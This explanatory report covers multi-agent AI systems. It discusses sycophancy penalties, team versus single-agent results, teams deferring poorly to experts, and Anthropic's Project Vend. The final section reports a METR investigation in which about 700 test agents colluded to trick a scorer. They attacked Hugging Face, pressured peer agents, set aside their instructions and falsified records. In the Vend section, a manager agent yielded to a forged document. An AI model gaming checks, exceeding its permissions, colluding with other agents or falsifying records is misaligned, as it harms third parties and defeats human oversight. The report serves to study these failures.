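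Developers could also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues prove what size of penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the result of training as little as possible. In the example of 51, the penalty is about 0.41, equal to the advantage that the raters gave to agreement, and the model would still agree 20% of the time. They didn't test their penalty, but they describe an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false claims. If the detector misses hints or selective framing, a model could learn to agree in those ways instead.

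Rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily make a model less sycophantic about opinions. After preference training, OLMo 3 had a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which usually means rewards for answers that a program can check. Yang and colleagues found that the model's rate of agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during that stage, a larger increase than preference training had caused in any of their three models. They don't explain the rise, but rewarding a model for solving problems doesn't directly train it to disagree with users about politics or philosophy.

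## What happens when teams of agents do real work?

Nearly all the experiments so far used questions that an agent can answer in a single reply. In longer work, such as researching a company or repairing software, an agent uses tools and chooses each next step based on the results, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. A team can divide such work, but its members then have to share what they find.

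### Teams compared with one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six tests that require tools. In the simplest kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs, without a vote or a check. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work, checked the results and combined them. In the third, the agents debated for several rounds to reach a consensus. The fourth was a hybrid, with both a coordinator and direct messages between the workers. The newest of the nine models used were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed by the single agent and by each kind of team except the hybrid.

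| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Coordinator | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Repairing software | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 | – |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

Teams did far better than a single agent on financial analysis and far worse on crafting tasks. Across all the tests and team structures, teams scored 0.3% lower on average than a single agent. The software and command-line tests had only 20 tasks per model, so differences of a few points there mean little.

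The records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. When a single agent researched a merger, it ran one search after another and covered too little. A team could give the news and regulation to one agent, the company's filings to another and the effects on operations to a third. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team gave each step to a different agent, including a check of the inventory, which all of them could already see. The agents' messages used up effort they needed for planning.

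Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent completes more than about 45% of the tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for the fact that all 260 results came from only six tests. The results still clearly showed that teams, too, do better on tasks that a single agent does well on than on harder ones. The table also contains an exception to the 45% pattern, because debate helped slightly on office tasks, where one agent already completed 63%.

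The teams may also have used more computation than the single agent, even though the researchers set equal limits on it. The single agent and the team with a coordinator each completed about 46% of tasks overall, but by the researchers' figures, the team completed about a third as many tasks per token, which implies that it used about three times as many tokens. A stricter comparison would probably make the teams look worse.

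### How errors spread through a team

In the study, separate agents "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for debate and 4.4 times with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text the agents produced. They don't mean that separate agents failed 17 times as often. The measure is puzzling for separate agents, because the researchers counted no coordination failures among them.

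The failure rates are easier to interpret. A single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, the separate agents on 63.0% (about 1.2 times as often), and agents with a coordinator on 53.7%. The 17.2 figure and its counterparts also didn't significantly predict success once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams.

Checking caught some mistakes. The rate at which agents overlooked something they had established earlier was 24.1% when they worked separately, 11.2% in debate and 8.3% with a coordinator. Contradictions fell from 16.8% among separate agents to 9.1% with a coordinator. Teams with a coordinator still did no better overall than one agent, probably because assigning and checking the work took effort away from doing it. The hybrid had the most elaborate communication and the highest rate of coordination failures, at 12.4%.

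These results provide little evidence about the majority votes in earlier experiments, because the program combined the separate agents' outputs without taking a vote. A mistake by one agent could therefore go straight into the final result even if the others had got it right.

Larger teams spend more of their effort on communication. Kim and colleagues estimate the number of turns that a team of n agents takes as

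2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

Three agents would need about 24 turns and six about 69, so doubling the team nearly triples the turns. These estimates come from a formula based on small teams, which may not hold for large ones. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. Token use doesn't show whether larger teams built applications that worked better.

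### Do teams follow their best member?

When one agent knows more than the others, the team could do well by following it. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* with teams of four agents that talked for four rounds and then voted. In one exercise, borrowed from research on human teams, the agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. The researchers gave one agent NASA's reasoning about every item. They scored each ranking by adding up how many places each item was from its position in NASA's.

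The team's error was 79% higher than the expert's when the other agents didn't know who the expert was, and 82% higher when they did. If the expert's ranking were off by 20 places in total, the team's would be off by about 36. In a similar exercise about survival at sea, the figures were 56% and 59%. Knowing who the expert was did help when the team had to rank candidates for student president and one agent held all the decisive facts, but the team's error was still 74% higher than the expert's.

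The agents could mostly identify the expert on their team, but they compromised instead of following the expert. In one discussion, the expert explained that a heating unit was of little use because the crew would land on the sunlit side of the moon in temperature-controlled spacesuits. Another agent acknowledged these points, then proposed moving the heater up to about eighth place as a compromise. In two of the three exercises, teams that compromised more fell further behind their expert. This is only a correlation, but it fits with teams of eight falling further behind than teams of two or four, since the expert makes up a smaller share of a larger team.

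Compromise also has an advantage. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, it did little damage. A team that quickly followed anyone who claimed to be an expert would probably be easier to sabotage.

The ranking exercises used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Pappu and colleagues also gave 100 questions from each of five tests to mixed teams of models, drawn from a pool that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

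| Test | Vote without discussion | Team discussion | Best single model | At least one member right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA | 73.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 14.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

The paper's summary reports that teams fell short of their best member by up to 41.1%. That figure compares the team with the last column, which the team could match only by knowing, for every question, which member was right. Compared with the best single model, the team was within two points on four tests and 10.5 points behind on MATH-500. So these teams didn't improve on their best member, though they came close to it on most tests.

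Discussion beat the vote on all five tests, probably because the vote counted the weakest model's answer as much as the strongest's. Discussion also used more computation, since the vote counted only one answer from each model. When the researchers told the team which member was most expert on each question, discussion beat the best single model on four tests, by 1.5 to 8 points. But they chose that expert by checking which model had done best on the question, which a developer couldn't do without the answers.

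There is less evidence about tool-using teams that mix stronger and weaker models. In a small test on web research, Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, a gain Kim and colleagues attribute largely to the stronger model.

### A manager for an eager shopkeeper

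A manager with authority might succeed where an expert among equals fails. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an attempt to use a manager to make an agent less eager to please customers. In the first phase, a Claude agent ran a small shop in the company's office, gave discounts and free items too readily, and lost money. For the second phase, the company added another Claude agent as manager. It set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. The manager was close to being a second agent with no user to please, although it sometimes dealt with customers too.

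Discounts fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, so some of the generosity had just shifted from discounts to refunds and credits. These cost the shop the full price, so one refund on a $10 item cancels the savings from refusing five 20% discounts on such items. The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the manager.

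Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots, much as copies of a model in a debate make correlated errors. When an engineer asked whether the shop would agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. At times the two agents chatted all night, congratulating each other on things like "eternal transcendence". The company later let reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop. An official-looking document claimed that the board had suspended the manager's powers. The manager discussed this with the shopkeeper and accepted it, and everything was free again.

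Other changes seem to have helped more. The shopkeeper now had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them, and Anthropic considers this requirement one of its most effective changes. The shopkeeper could also see what each item had cost and take payment before placing an order. A separate agent for custom merchandise also did well, and the company attributes this partly to the clear division of roles. That agent took over part of the shopkeeper's work, while the manager mostly supervised work the shopkeeper was already doing.

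The company also moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to newer models, improved the instructions, and found that its employees had grown tired of pressing for deals. There was no similar shop without a manager for comparison, so the manager's effect on discounts is unknown. The approval rate is better evidence about the manager because it directly reflects the manager's decisions, and it suggests that the manager was nearly as eager to please as the agent it supervised.

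### How misconduct spread in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examines how the agents came to act together. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and records of their reasoning.

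OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and while looking for ways to cheat, they found they could leave each other messages in a shared software system. Within five days, about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them.

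The attack spread quickly once it looked likely to succeed. After one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, the share of agents on the message board that took part rose from about 20% to over 90% within a day. METR looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them also joined quickly. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but they joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

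Agents also gave one another work. One coordinated hundreds of others, and 9 of the 30 agents METR sampled at random had received assignments that traced back to it. Some agents recruited others that had little computing budget left and pressed them to run experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, so that the rest could learn from the results. Agents set aside their instructions, and in some cases their own chance of success, at the request of other agents. This goes well beyond the conformity seen in short debates, where an agent only gives up an answer.

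The group did develop rules that let one agent tell others to wait or veto a plan. Agents used these rules mainly to avoid interfering with one another's work, and didn't use them to question its purpose. The rules also didn't always give agents a real chance to object. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody replied.

While hundreds of agents carried on with the attack, at least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Fewer than 10% of the 533 agents stayed out or joined late, and some of these may have been busy with other projects.

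The agents also spread a factual mistake. After reading a paper about the test, they believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI hadn't included such a check, so a simple way of cheating that they had found early on would already have worked. They passed the false belief on to newcomers and spent days trying to get around the nonexistent check. The group didn't correct the mistake during the period METR studied, even though hundreds of agents were working on the problem.

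METR's account has limits. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information, although METR says its report flags any omission important to its conclusions. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had also taken part in the attack, and METR found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. About 7% of the records contained small falsifications that those agents had made while testing ways to alter the records.

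The proportion that joined, 700 out of 1,200, also isn't a sound estimate of how often agents in general would join. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found the message board had usually gone looking for a way to cheat. The incident shows that misconduct can spread among many agents, but without a comparison group it can't show how likely this is or how much the agents influenced one another.

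About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single internal research model. Many might have joined for the same reasons even if no other agent had told them about the opportunity. A researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could have made them treat requests from strangers as instructions. An experiment in a sealed simulation could separate these explanations by giving copies of the same model the same impossible tasks and opportunity to cheat, but letting only half of them read other agents' messages.
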